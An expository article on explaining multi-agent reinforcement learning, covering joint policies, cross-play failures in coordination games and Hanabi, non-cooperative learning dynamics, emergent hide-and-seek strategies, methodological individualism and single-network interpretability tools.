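# Explaining agents that learn together: from individual policies to team behaviour

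## Agents that learn together and what an explanation of them must cover

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour while the others adjust theirs. Researchers have used it to train game-playing teams, warehouse robots, simulated drivers and, more recently, groups of language models. Training usually produces a set of neural networks, which contain no readable reasons for what they do. When there is more than one agent, a researcher must also work out whose behaviour needs explaining. In a warehouse with ten robots, the explanation might need to cover the one that stopped, the two that blocked each other, or the whole pattern of which robot fetches what.

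### Policies, single and joint

An agent, in this field, is a system that observes, acts and, during training, changes its policy in response to feedback. At each time step it receives an observation of the environment and takes an action. The environment then passes from its current state (the full description of how things stand) to a new one and issues a reward, which is just a number. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the agent's action probabilities for each observation. The return is the sum of rewards that an agent or team collects in an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Many algorithms count later rewards for less. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a doctoral thesis, writes the return from step $t$ onwards as

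$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives back the plain sum.

An agent often sees only part of the state, so its latest observation can be ambiguous. For example, a corridor may look the same on the way out and on the way back. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) therefore defines an agent's policy as a function of its whole history of actions and observations, and warns that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse.

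A small game from *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) serves as an example for what follows. Two agents move on a flat plane with two circular regions, A and B. Everything outside the circles is region C. The agents move by applying a force at each step, and an episode lasts 50 steps. Each agent receives a reward of 1 at any step when both are in A, or when one is in A and the other is in B. Otherwise, both receive 0. Each agent's return is therefore at most 50, minus the steps they spend travelling.

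The rules are simple, but they can make rewards hard to get. Region B gives a reward only if the partner is in A, so two agents that both head for B get nothing. When both agents are in C, neither can get a reward by entering a circle alone, so early in training there may be no reward to learn from.

The joint policy is the policies of all agents taken together, giving probabilities for every combination of actions. Omidshafiei and colleagues write it as a product of the individual policies, given the state:

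$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi^i(a^i \mid s)$$

Here $a$ is the joint action, with one entry $a^i$ for each of the $N$ agents. When agents see only part of the state, Amato replaces $s$ in each factor with that agent's own history. In both cases, multiplying the policies means that the agents pick their actions independently once the policies' inputs are fixed.

This restriction rules out even some simple forms of coordination. Suppose each agent makes only one choice, between A and B, from the same starting state. If each picks A with probability one half, all four combinations are equally likely and each agent earns 0.75 on average. A designer might instead want the agents always to split up, half the time as (A,B) and half the time as (B,A). No product of two policies gives that result, because each agent would have to choose A half the time, and both would then choose B a quarter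 of the time. The designer could get the split only if the state included something that determined which agent chose A, such as a coin toss visible to both agents or the direction in which the partner has already begun to move. This is possible in the full game, which runs for 50 steps, because each policy in the formula depends on the current state. The agents' movements over an episode can therefore be tightly correlated even though the product formula holds at every step.

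This formula gives some support to both sides of the later dispute. The individual policies completely determine the joint policy. But "the pair covers both regions" describes team-level behaviour, a pattern in the agents' joint actions that no single agent's actions display. The policy "always go to B" also earns either 1 per step or nothing, depending on the co-player (any other agent in the same environment, whether partner or opponent), so it has no value of its own.

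### Whose reward, and who sees what in training

The region game is cooperative because both agents always receive the same reward. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) formalises this as $r(s,a,i) = r(s,a,j)$ for every state $s$, joint action $a$ and pair of agents $i$ and $j$. In a competitive setting, such as chess, one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive settings, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In Clean Up, a standard example, agents earn reward by eating apples, but the apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a polluted river. Cleaning earns no reward by default, but Grupen added a reward of 0.01 for it, against 1 for an apple, because training took much longer without it. An explanation of why an agent in that experiment is "public-spirited" would have to mention this added reward.

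Many tasks combine cooperation and competition. In Capture the Flag, teammates share the reward for a capture while the two teams compete, so each agent is a partner to some players and an opponent to others.

Settings also differ in what information the training algorithm may use. At one extreme, a single controller chooses every agent's action, both in training and afterwards. This allows close coordination, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With three options each, two agents have 9 joint actions and ten agents have 59,049. At the other extreme, each agent learns alone from its own observations and treats the others as part of the environment. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained the agents of the region game in this decentralised way. According to Amato, the most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which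 the algorithm may draw on all agents' observations, their policies or the true state during training, but each agent afterwards acts only on its own history. Amato knows of no formal definition of this arrangement, and he includes any method that uses central information during learning.

Centralised training may shape a policy with information that the agent never observes afterwards, so a study of the agent's inputs when it acts will miss that influence. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) describes a separate difficulty with decentralised execution. Because each policy governs only local behaviour, possibly without any information about what the other agents are doing, the order of tasks across the team and who cooperated with whom are hard to infer from the raw records.

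### What counts as an explanation

A team's return is not enough to explain what its agents have learned. In a related task, Omidshafiei and colleagues rewarded three agents for climbing any of three hills and repeated the training 50 times. Two of the runs ended with similar returns, but agents 0 and 2 had learned to behave differently across them, while agent 1 had not. The region game has the same problem because (A,A), (A,B) and (B,A) all earn the same reward. A return near 50 shows that the pair has found a rewarded combination, but not which one.

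For these systems, interpretability means putting decisions into terms a person can understand. An intrinsically interpretable policy, such as a decision tree, has a readable structure from the start, while a post-hoc method explains a policy after it has been trained. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) favour post-hoc methods because they think intrinsic interpretability often reduces performance and scales badly to many agents. However, Grupen built policies that make decisions using human-readable concepts and reports that they performed about as well as ordinary ones.

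Methods differ as well in the evidence they use. Some open the network. A linear probe, for instance, is a small model $g(z) = w^{\top}z + b$ which a researcher fits to the activations $z$ of one layer in order to predict some named fact, say whether the partner is in region A. If the probe predicts correctly on examples it was not fitted to, the layer carries information about that fact. (Whether the policy makes any use of the information is a separate matter, and the probe alone cannot settle it.)

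Other methods use only observed behaviour and do not examine the network. Omidshafiei and colleagues group behaviours using only recorded states and actions. Boggess and colleagues use records of tasks that agents completed, such as rescuing a victim or putting out a fire. Their algorithm draws a diagram with tasks as nodes, labelled with the agents that did them, and adds an arrow between two tasks only where the records establish their order. It uses a set of these diagrams to answer questions such as "When do these agents do this task?", "Why don't they do it under these conditions?" and "What do they do next?" An answer might be that agents 2 and 4 complete task C only once task A is done, and that task B *may* need to be done too, where "may" means that the order cannot be determined from the records. In user studies, people given these summaries and explanations answered more questions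 about the agents correctly. This helps an operator in the field understand what the team does and under which conditions, but it does not show how the networks produce that behaviour.

### Levels of explanation, and time

Every explanation has a level, which is the unit it explains: part of a network, one policy, a pair or subgroup, a team, or a population of agents over training. Grupen lists questions that multi-agent interpretability should be able to answer and divides them into "low-level" questions about behaviour and "high-level" questions about strategy. The table shows three of these alongside two questions from the study of single networks.

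| Level of explanation | A question at this level | Place in Grupen's list |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a network | Does this layer carry information about where a co-player is? | Not on it |
| One policy | Which features of its observation drive this agent's choice of action? | Not on it |
| Pair or subgroup | How far do one agent's behavioural cues influence its teammates? | Low-level |
| Team | Do the agents coordinate, act independently, or do some of both? | High-level |
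| Population over training | When, if at all, do strategic behaviours such as role assignment emerge? | High-level |

Grupen's list has two more entries. One, at the pair level, is how much information agents exchange implicitly through their ordinary actions. The other, at the team level, is whether agents with mixed motives act selfishly or in a way that improves social welfare. Even the low-level questions on the list are about interactions between agents. Much of what Poupart and colleagues recommend is aimed at the inside of a single network, which is a lower level than any on the list. Work at the pair level has continued. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to measure an agent's effect on its co-players' decisions from the policies alone, without looking at rewards.

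In the region game, each of the five levels calls for a different investigation. Inside agent 1's network, a researcher could look for activations that track whether agent 0 is in A. For agent 1's policy as a whole, they could ask which inputs, its own position or its partner's, determine where it heads. For the pair, they could force agent 0 to stay in region B and see whether agent 1 diverts to A. For the team, they could test whether the agents have divided the regions between them or have both learned to go to A, which each could do without regard for the other. Across all 50 training runs, they could count how often each rewarded combination appears and measure how early it becomes stable.

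Answering one of these questions may not answer the next. For example, agent 1's network might represent the partner's position in detail even if agent 1 goes to A regardless of where the partner is. Credit assignment, or working out each agent's share of the joint reward, is a separate task. It is a form of attribution in the broad sense of assigning shares of an outcome, or responsibility for it, to agents or their actions.

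At any of these levels, an explanation can cover a single step, an episode, or the whole of training. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) groups existing methods in roughly this way and finds that each falls short when there are many agents. Methods that rank the features of an observation by importance usually explain one decision at a time and handle longer patterns poorly. Methods that summarise long-term behaviour need so much computation that they have been limited to small, single-agent problems. Methods that study the learning process can identify the experiences that shaped an agent, but they generally do not explain why it takes a particular action given a particular observation.

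One result in the region game seems to need an explanation on the longest of these time scales. Going to A is never worse than going to B, whatever the partner does, yet in some of the 50 runs one of the agents settled in B. The agent's inputs at any one step will show how it gets to B, but not why it prefers B. The preference probably comes from training. Once the partner is reliably in A, both circles give the same reward, so an agent that happened to reach B first receives no feedback that would move it. Researchers now study the course of training in much larger systems too. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies language models that play Full-Press Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and long-term planning. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into simpler features, together with summaries written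 by other language models. The summaries reveal shifts in strategy that are hard to detect from the activations alone.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should focus on individual agents, the group, or the link between them. Poupart and colleagues hold that a researcher can study each agent independently, using methods developed for single networks. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues for explaining large populations at the group level, because their dense interactions produce patterns, and describing the members is no substitute for describing those patterns. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) connects the two levels, calling an account incomplete if it gives the starting structure and the final pattern but omits the interactions that lead from one to the other.

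## What changes when several agents learn at once

A team is in some ways a bigger version of a single agent, and to that extent methods built for one network should carry over, though they will take more work to apply. But a team also raises problems that don't arise with a single agent, and these make the dispute over where an explanation should focus much more important.

### More combinations to check

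Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions at every step, and an eleventh agent would multiply that by five. That is too many to test what the team would have earned under each one. Changing one agent's action at a time leaves only 40 alternatives (four unused actions for each of ten agents), and changing two agents' actions together leaves 720. But these smaller sets of tests can miss effects that appear only when more agents change their actions together. When both agents in the region game are outside the circles, for example, moving one agent at a time would produce no reward, wrongly suggesting that neither agent's position matters.

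The joint policy is the product of the agents' individual policies, so ten lists of five probabilities are enough to specify it for a given set of observations. The rewards are harder to describe compactly because they can depend on the whole combination of actions.

Still, this is only a difference in size, and a single agent can have just as many actions. A robot arm with ten joints and five settings per joint has 9,765,625. Researchers who study such agents already have to decide which alternatives to test.

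### Policies that only work with the right partner

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use a simple game to show what happens when agents train separately and then meet. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, the reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

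In self-play, agents train and play with the same co-players. A pair that trains this way learns to match on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, rather than on the lever with a reward of 0.9. A second pair, starting from different random settings, does the same, but the nine levers are interchangeable, so the two pairs will probably settle on different ones. If a researcher swaps partners between the pairs, the new pairs match about one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both original pairs had learned to pull the 0.9 lever, they would still have earned 0.9 after the swap. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment, the self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

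Cross-play is the name for this test with co-players from a separate training run. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two training runs, $k$ and $m$, in a two-player game as

$$XP(k, m) = \frac{J_{km} + J_{mk}}{2}$$

where $J_{km}$ is the expected return when run $k$ supplies the first player and run $m$ the second. Pairing a run with itself gives the self-play score. A large gap between the two scores means that the agents rely on conventions peculiar to their own training run.

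A partner can be counted as part of an agent's surroundings, but the task description doesn't fix the partner's policy as it fixes a lone agent's surroundings. Two agents that train separately in the same maze may learn different shortest routes, and both routes still work. Two agents that train separately on the lever game can each learn a policy that would work perfectly with the right partner, yet get no reward together. A complete description of one agent's policy, such as "this agent always pulls lever 4", may therefore not show whether the policy is a good one, because that depends on which lever the partner pulls.

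Hu and colleagues propose a training method, other-play, that prepares an agent for partners with different conventions. It maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[ J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return, the superscripts mark the first and second player, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling of things that the rules treat as interchangeable. In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine equal levers. Always pulling lever 4 then scores 1/9, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. The odd lever scores 0.9, because no relabelling moves it.

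Hanabi, a cooperative card game, shows the same effect in a much more complicated setting. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and they give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank while trying to play the cards in order. A perfect score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading learning method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 in cross-play, when paired with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a side task, predicting whether each card was playable, raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

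The researchers also asked 20 people from a board-game club to play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the agent trained by other-play and 9.15 with the one trained by self-play. The sample is small, but the difference is consistent with the cross-play results.

More recent results suggest that a single training setting can account for much of the failure. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with independent PPO, a standard algorithm, and varied its entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training encourages an agent to keep its choices random. After training, they made every agent take its most probable action.

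| Training in Hanabi | Players | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (Hu and colleagues) | 2 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play and side task (Hu and colleagues) | 2 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| PPO, entropy coefficient 0.01 (Forkel and colleagues) | 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| PPO, entropy coefficient 0.01 (Forkel and colleagues) | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| PPO, entropy coefficient 0.05 (Forkel and colleagues) | 2 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
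| PPO, entropy coefficient 0.05 (Forkel and colleagues) | 4 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

With four players and the low coefficient, the agents are nearly perfect with their own partners but almost useless with other agents' partners. Their self-play score does not show this weakness. The higher coefficient lowers that score by a quarter of a point and almost eliminates the weakness.

Forkel and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised form of training with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every history and action, a strong enough bonus for randomness makes training reach the same joint policy from every starting point, though that policy may be a poor one. In Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, they closed the gap only by setting the bonus so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

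All of these tests compare training runs that mostly share the same code. Separately built agents might differ more. Wolski and colleagues checked this for other-play in Yokai by varying details of the code, such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of layers. They kept the 11 of 22 versions that performed well enough in self-play. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between runs of the same version and 4.85 between runs of different versions, which is not a meaningful difference. This supports the usual practice of testing across runs, though only for one game and for agents trained with other-play.

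### Learners without a common loss

In these tests, the co-players had finished training. When agents train together, each one adapts to partners or opponents that are still changing.

Training a single network usually means gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that reduces its loss fastest. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network is doing. In reinforcement learning, it is roughly the return with its sign reversed. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) show in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* what can go wrong when each learner has its own loss.

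In the simplest version of their example, player 1 controls a number $x$ and has the loss $xy$. Player 2 controls $y$ and has the loss $-xy$. If both descend their own loss at the same time, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\partial (xy)}{\partial x} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\frac{\partial (-xy)}{\partial y} = x$$

The squared distance from the origin never changes, because

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = 2x(-y) + 2y(x) = 0$$

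So the pair moves round a circle. Starting from $(1, 0)$, the path is $x = \cos t$, $y = \sin t$, repeating every $2\pi$ units of time. The players never get any closer to the origin, which is the game's equilibrium, the point where neither player can do better by changing its own number alone.

Actual training takes steps of some finite size $\eta$, which makes matters worse. The new values are $x - \eta y$ and $y + \eta x$, and

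$$(x - \eta y)^2 + (y + \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore takes the pair further from the equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.1$ a full lap takes about 63 steps and leaves the players about 37% further out than when they started.

No single loss could produce this path. Following the downhill direction of a fixed function always lowers it until the motion stops, so the path cannot come back to its starting point. The same conclusion follows from the derivatives. Collect the two players' gradients into a vector, $\xi = (y, -x)$, and differentiate it to get the Jacobian, the matrix of its rates of change:

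$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $\xi$ were the gradient of a single function, this matrix would be symmetric, because the order of differentiation does not matter. Here it is antisymmetric, meaning that flipping it across the diagonal reverses every sign. Player 2's number affects player 1's gradient in exactly the opposite way to how player 1's number affects player 2's.

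Balduzzi and colleagues build their analysis on the fact that any such matrix splits into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$H = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(H + H^{\top}), \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(H - H^{\top})$$

When $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and all the players are in effect descending one function. When $S$ is zero everywhere, it is a Hamiltonian game, named after the equations physicists use for systems such as orbiting planets. A Hamiltonian game conserves a quantity, which in the $xy$ game is half the squared distance from the origin. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) use the same split in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* to motivate a correction to gradient descent that helps it find stable points.

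Most games have both parts. Suppose that each player in the $xy$ game also incurs a small penalty for large numbers, $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon x^2$ for player 1 and $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon y^2$ for player 2. Now $S$ has $\varepsilon$ on its diagonal, $A$ is the same as before, and the path spirals inwards. With finite steps, it spirals inwards only if the step size $\eta$ is less than $2\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the limit is about 0.2, whereas without the rotation any step size below 20 would work. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that the rotation can make learning very slow even where it converges.

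The result does not apply to every team. If both players had the loss $xy$, then $\xi$ would be $(y, x)$ and the matrix would be symmetric. The matrix is also symmetric whenever any number of agents share one return and follow its exact gradient. The agents share one return in the lever game, the region game and Hanabi. Practical algorithms depart from the exact gradient, but this can also happen with a single agent. For example, Forkel and colleagues note that the usual update with a bonus for randomness is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

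Opposed interests also don't always lead to cycling. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of two players with losses $x^2 + y^2$ and $-(x^2 + y^2)$, where the first player chooses $x$ and the second chooses $y$. One player's loss is the other's gain, but neither player's gradient depends on the other's choice, and both are descending the same function, $x^2 - y^2$.

Training without a common loss differs in kind from ordinary training, but the difference comes from having several objectives rather than several agents. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, also lack a common loss, and people usually treat them as one system.

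Rock-paper-scissors has this kind of rotation built into its strategies. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, then paper earns 0.25 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25, so a learner shifts towards paper. The opponent then does better with scissors, and the learner improves by moving towards rock. Each change helps against the opponent's current strategy, but the learner can end up where it began. To explain why a learner is playing paper now, a researcher has to know that the opponent had been playing too much rock.

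A single skill rating cannot describe policies that beat each other in a circle. Suppose that among three trained policies, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The log-odds of each win are $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. A rating system such as Elo, from chess, treats log-odds as differences between ratings, up to a change of scale. Around the circle, these differences must add up to zero because each rating is added once and subtracted once, but the measured log-odds add up to about 6.6. Elo would give the three policies equal ratings and wrongly predict that every match is even.

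### What reward curves leave out

With no single objective, there is also no obvious measure of progress. In a well-known OpenAI study, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders receive 1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything, so the hiders can prepare. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, there are no other rewards, including for touching objects.

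| Phase | New behaviour | Episodes so far (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers follow | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them in place | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the shelter | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there | 110 million |
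| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last phase. Box surfing works only because the simulation lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is gripping, which they had not planned for. The sequence also depends on the training setup. Fewer phases appeared when the layouts varied less, and the agents never reached ramp defence when the training batches were much smaller.

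A reward curve is a poor record of all this. One team's reward is the other's with the sign reversed, so the curve stays flat whether both sides improve equally or neither learns anything. Baker and colleagues also observe that the hiders' reward keeps falling even after they discover surf defence, probably because teams of one or two hiders often have too little time to lock every box. Someone who saw only the curve could conclude that the hiders had learned nothing.

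Ratings such as Elo show whether a policy beats its earlier versions, but they do not show whether it has found a new strategy or improved an old one. The researchers therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These counts match several phases well. For instance, hiders lock more boxes during preparation once they learn surf defence, and teams of two and three lock 25% and 36% more than a single hider does. That is some evidence that the hiders divide the work, although it is far less than double or triple. But somebody has to think of each statistic in advance, and total movement does not show where a box went. (Omidshafiei and colleagues later separated saved hide-and-seek policies automatically.)

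Baker and colleagues also tested the agents on five new tasks, such as returning to a starting point after locking a box. Agents with hide-and-seek training did better on three of the five than agents that started from scratch or had trained only to explore. Their memory, as measured by the navigation tasks, improved during hide-and-seek training. Surprisingly, their performance on the building tasks had no relation to the phases, even though they had learned to build shelters. The researchers suggest that the skills are too entangled with the original game to transfer easily.

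In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with one hider and one seeker taking turns, each controlled by a pretrained AI model that writes short programs. After every round of five games, each side reviewed what had happened and added notes to a "playbook" for the next round. Hiders built a shelter by round 4, and seekers crossed a wall with a ramp by round 10. The researchers warn against comparing this directly with the millions of episodes in the earlier study, since these models already knew about ramps and walls from pretraining. For explanation, the more interesting difference is that the changes in strategy leave a written record. However, the report describes a single recorded run and does not test whether the notes give the real reasons for what the agents did.

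In cooperative games, reward curves can hide changes too. Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, propose three simple measures to report alongside the team's return. One is the entropy of each agent's policy, which measures how random its choices are:

$$H(\pi_i) = -\sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid o_i) \log \pi_i(a \mid o_i)$$

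With five equally likely actions it is 1.61. If the agent chooses one action 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it falls to 0.22. Another is update divergence, which compares the current policy $\pi_i$ with the old one $\pi_i'$:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_i') = \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid o_i) \log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid o_i)}{\pi_i'(a \mid o_i)}$$

Entropy and divergence can give different results. If an agent goes from choosing A 90% of the time to choosing B 90% of the time, its entropy stays the same, but the divergence is 1.76, which is large. The remaining measure, task switching, counts how often an agent takes each action during evaluation and converts the counts into shares with a softmax function. As written, the formula exaggerates small differences, since an action used ten more times than another gets about 22,000 times its share. Plain frequencies would be easier to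 read.

Khlifi and colleagues used these measures to investigate why one common algorithm, MAPPO, did worse than another, MAA2C, at a task where agents gather food together. The entropy and divergence suggested that MAPPO's policies had settled too early and stayed stuck for over a million steps. The difference in performance appeared across ten training runs, but this diagnosis is based on only one. In a simulated warehouse, they found that the successful policies relied heavily on one action, which the failing algorithms had not learned to exploit. Earlier researchers had blamed those failures on rare rewards.

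All three measures describe one agent at a time. Two robots could have identical action counts whether they shared the work or got in each other's way. Grupen studied relations between agents in a Capture the Flag game in which rewards oscillated during training. He replaced the agents' internal estimates of named facts, such as where an opponent was, and measured how much their performance fell. One red agent depended only on its estimates of its own flag and the attacking opponent, while its teammate depended on estimates of both flags and both opponents. Grupen concluded that the first was defending and the second attacking, a division of roles that the team's reward did not reveal.

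Even a single agent's return can hide which of several equally good behaviours it has learned, so cooperative teams mostly face a larger version of the same problem. Competition creates a different kind of problem, because the return measures an agent only relative to opponents that are also changing.

### Is a team just one large model?

If one program receives every agent's observations and picks every agent's action, it is arguably a single model with many outputs, much like the robot arm, which an engineer can explain in the same way.

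The sceptic is right if the program receives all the agents' observations, chooses their actions together, trains on one objective and never has to work with parts trained elsewhere. It then has no co-players with different conventions and no competing losses. It still has a very large number of possible actions, and its reward curve may still hide changes in behaviour, but single networks can have both problems.

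Few of the teams described so far meet these conditions. A small game that Forkel and colleagues take from earlier work shows why it matters who sees what. Alice sees a pet, equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but Bob does not. Alice can turn a signal on or off without reducing the reward, or show Bob the pet, which reduces it by 3. Either player can also end the game for a reward of 1. The pair gains 10 if Bob guesses the pet correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong.

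A central controller would see the pet and guess correctly, earning 10 without the signal. Alice and Bob can also earn 10, but only if "on" means cat to both of them or dog to both of them. If they learned opposite conventions in separate runs, they lose 10 every time. Without a shared convention, their best option is for Alice to give up some reward to let Bob see the pet, which earns 7. The signal's meaning needs explaining only because Bob cannot see what Alice sees. For the same reason, a controller that saw every hand in Hanabi would not need hints.

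Central training still leaves a team of separate agents rather than one model. In hide-and-seek, the part of the system that estimates future rewards has access to the full state of the world during training, but each agent acts on its own observations and memory. The agents also share one set of weights, but they are not a single controller because each copy receives different inputs. Even if one program controlled both the hiders and the seekers, it would still be training on two opposed objectives.

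A weaker version of the claim is harder to reject. All the agents' networks together can be described as one model with some connections missing, since each agent's action probabilities depend only on its own history. This description is accurate for a team that shares one reward and always stays together, and it may be enough to predict what the team will do. But the missing connections are a large part of what needs explaining, because they are why agents such as Alice have to signal. The description also stops being useful when someone replaces a member of the team, for example when a warehouse buys one robot from a different supplier. In Hanabi, the SAD agents' score fell from 23.97 points to 2.52 when they played with a partner from another training run.

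## The view that each agent should be explained on its own

When agents act separately, a team has no network of its own. In the region game, each agent's network computes that agent's action, and the environment responds to the two actions. "The pair covers both regions" may be a true description of the result, but the description doesn't cause either agent to act. If the pattern does affect what happens next, because agent 1 stays in B as long as its partner is in A, it can only do so through agent 1's observation of its partner and how agent 1's network processes that observation. Anyone who knew both policies, the rules of the environment and the starting state could calculate the probability of every possible episode without referring to a team.

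Besides this main argument, there are practical arguments for explaining agents one at a time. A team of ten has at most ten networks to study, even though it may have millions of joint actions. Also, to correct the team's behaviour, an engineer will usually have to change the weights or inputs of a particular agent.

### The same argument about human societies

Social scientists call this position methodological individualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* (2005) credits the sociologist Max Weber with introducing the doctrine. In *Methodological Individualism* (2017), Ylikoski traces the name to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who used it in 1908 for a method of economic theory. In the 1950s J. W. N. Watkins, a student of the philosopher Karl Popper, turned the idea into a general thesis about social explanation.

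Watkins held that the social world ultimately consists of individual people, who act according to their dispositions and their understanding of their situation. An economist might explain inflation by full employment. Watkins called this a "half-way" explanation, because it explains one large-scale phenomenon by another. A "rock-bottom" explanation would deduce the inflation from individuals' dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations. Jon Elster, who tried in the 1980s to rebuild Marxist theory along these lines, wrote that all social phenomena are "in principle explicable in ways that only involve individuals". He still allowed social scientists to talk about firms and nations, as shorthand or because they lacked the data to do better.

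The doctrine is less extreme than it may sound. Watkins included relations between people in his rock-bottom explanations, and he let the individuals stay anonymous, with only typical dispositions. According to Ylikoski, most individualists mainly wanted to get rid of suspicious causes, such as historical laws that override what people do, or social classes with goals of their own. The same rule seems sensible for learning agents. It would exclude "the team wanted to cover both regions" unless somebody could show what this wanting consists of in each agent's network.

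Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, argued that the doctrine runs into trouble over what counts as a fact about an individual. He arranged such facts from the least to the most social. Learning agents have rough counterparts to each kind:

| Lukes's examples | A counterpart for a learning agent |
|---|---|
| Genetic make-up, brain states | Weights, activations |
| Aggression, stimulus and response | Moves away from approaching objects |
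| Co-operation, power | Helps its partner |
| Cashing cheques, voting | Defends its team's flag |

If individualists allow only the facts at the top, they rule out most explanations people ordinarily accept, and Lukes saw no sign that anyone could derive social life from brain states. If they also allow the facts at the bottom, their explanations already refer to the group, because nobody can cash a cheque without a bank and no agent can defend its team's flag without a team.

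The first half of this dilemma is weaker for neural networks than for people. Researchers have every weight of a trained network and can run it as often as they like, so they can reproduce a team's behaviour from the top row alone. But to put that behaviour into terms a person can understand, they have to translate activations into facts such as "my partner is in A", which mention other agents. Watkins's version permits this because it allows relations. Ylikoski reports the complaint of another critic, Geoffrey Hodgson, that once relations are allowed there is little left to disagree about. For learning agents, there is at least a disagreement about whether studying one network at a time will provide most of the explanation.

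### Single-model tools on one member of a team

Researchers developed most of their interpretability tools for single networks, and each of them can be applied to agent 1 in the region game. Input attribution scores each part of an observation by how much it affects the agent's choice. One common score is the size of the gradient,

$$\left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right|$$

where $f$ is an output of the network, such as the probability of moving towards B, and $x_j$ is one input, such as the partner's horizontal position. A score near zero means that a small change in that input would make almost no difference at that moment.

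With a linear probe, a researcher has to choose in advance which fact to look for, such as whether the partner is in A. A sparse autoencoder does not need this. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's $d$ activations, $x$, as a much longer list of $m$ features, $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad m \gg d$$

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $x$ accurately from $z$, with a penalty for large values in $z$, so most features are zero at any moment. One of the nonzero features might be active only when the partner enters A.

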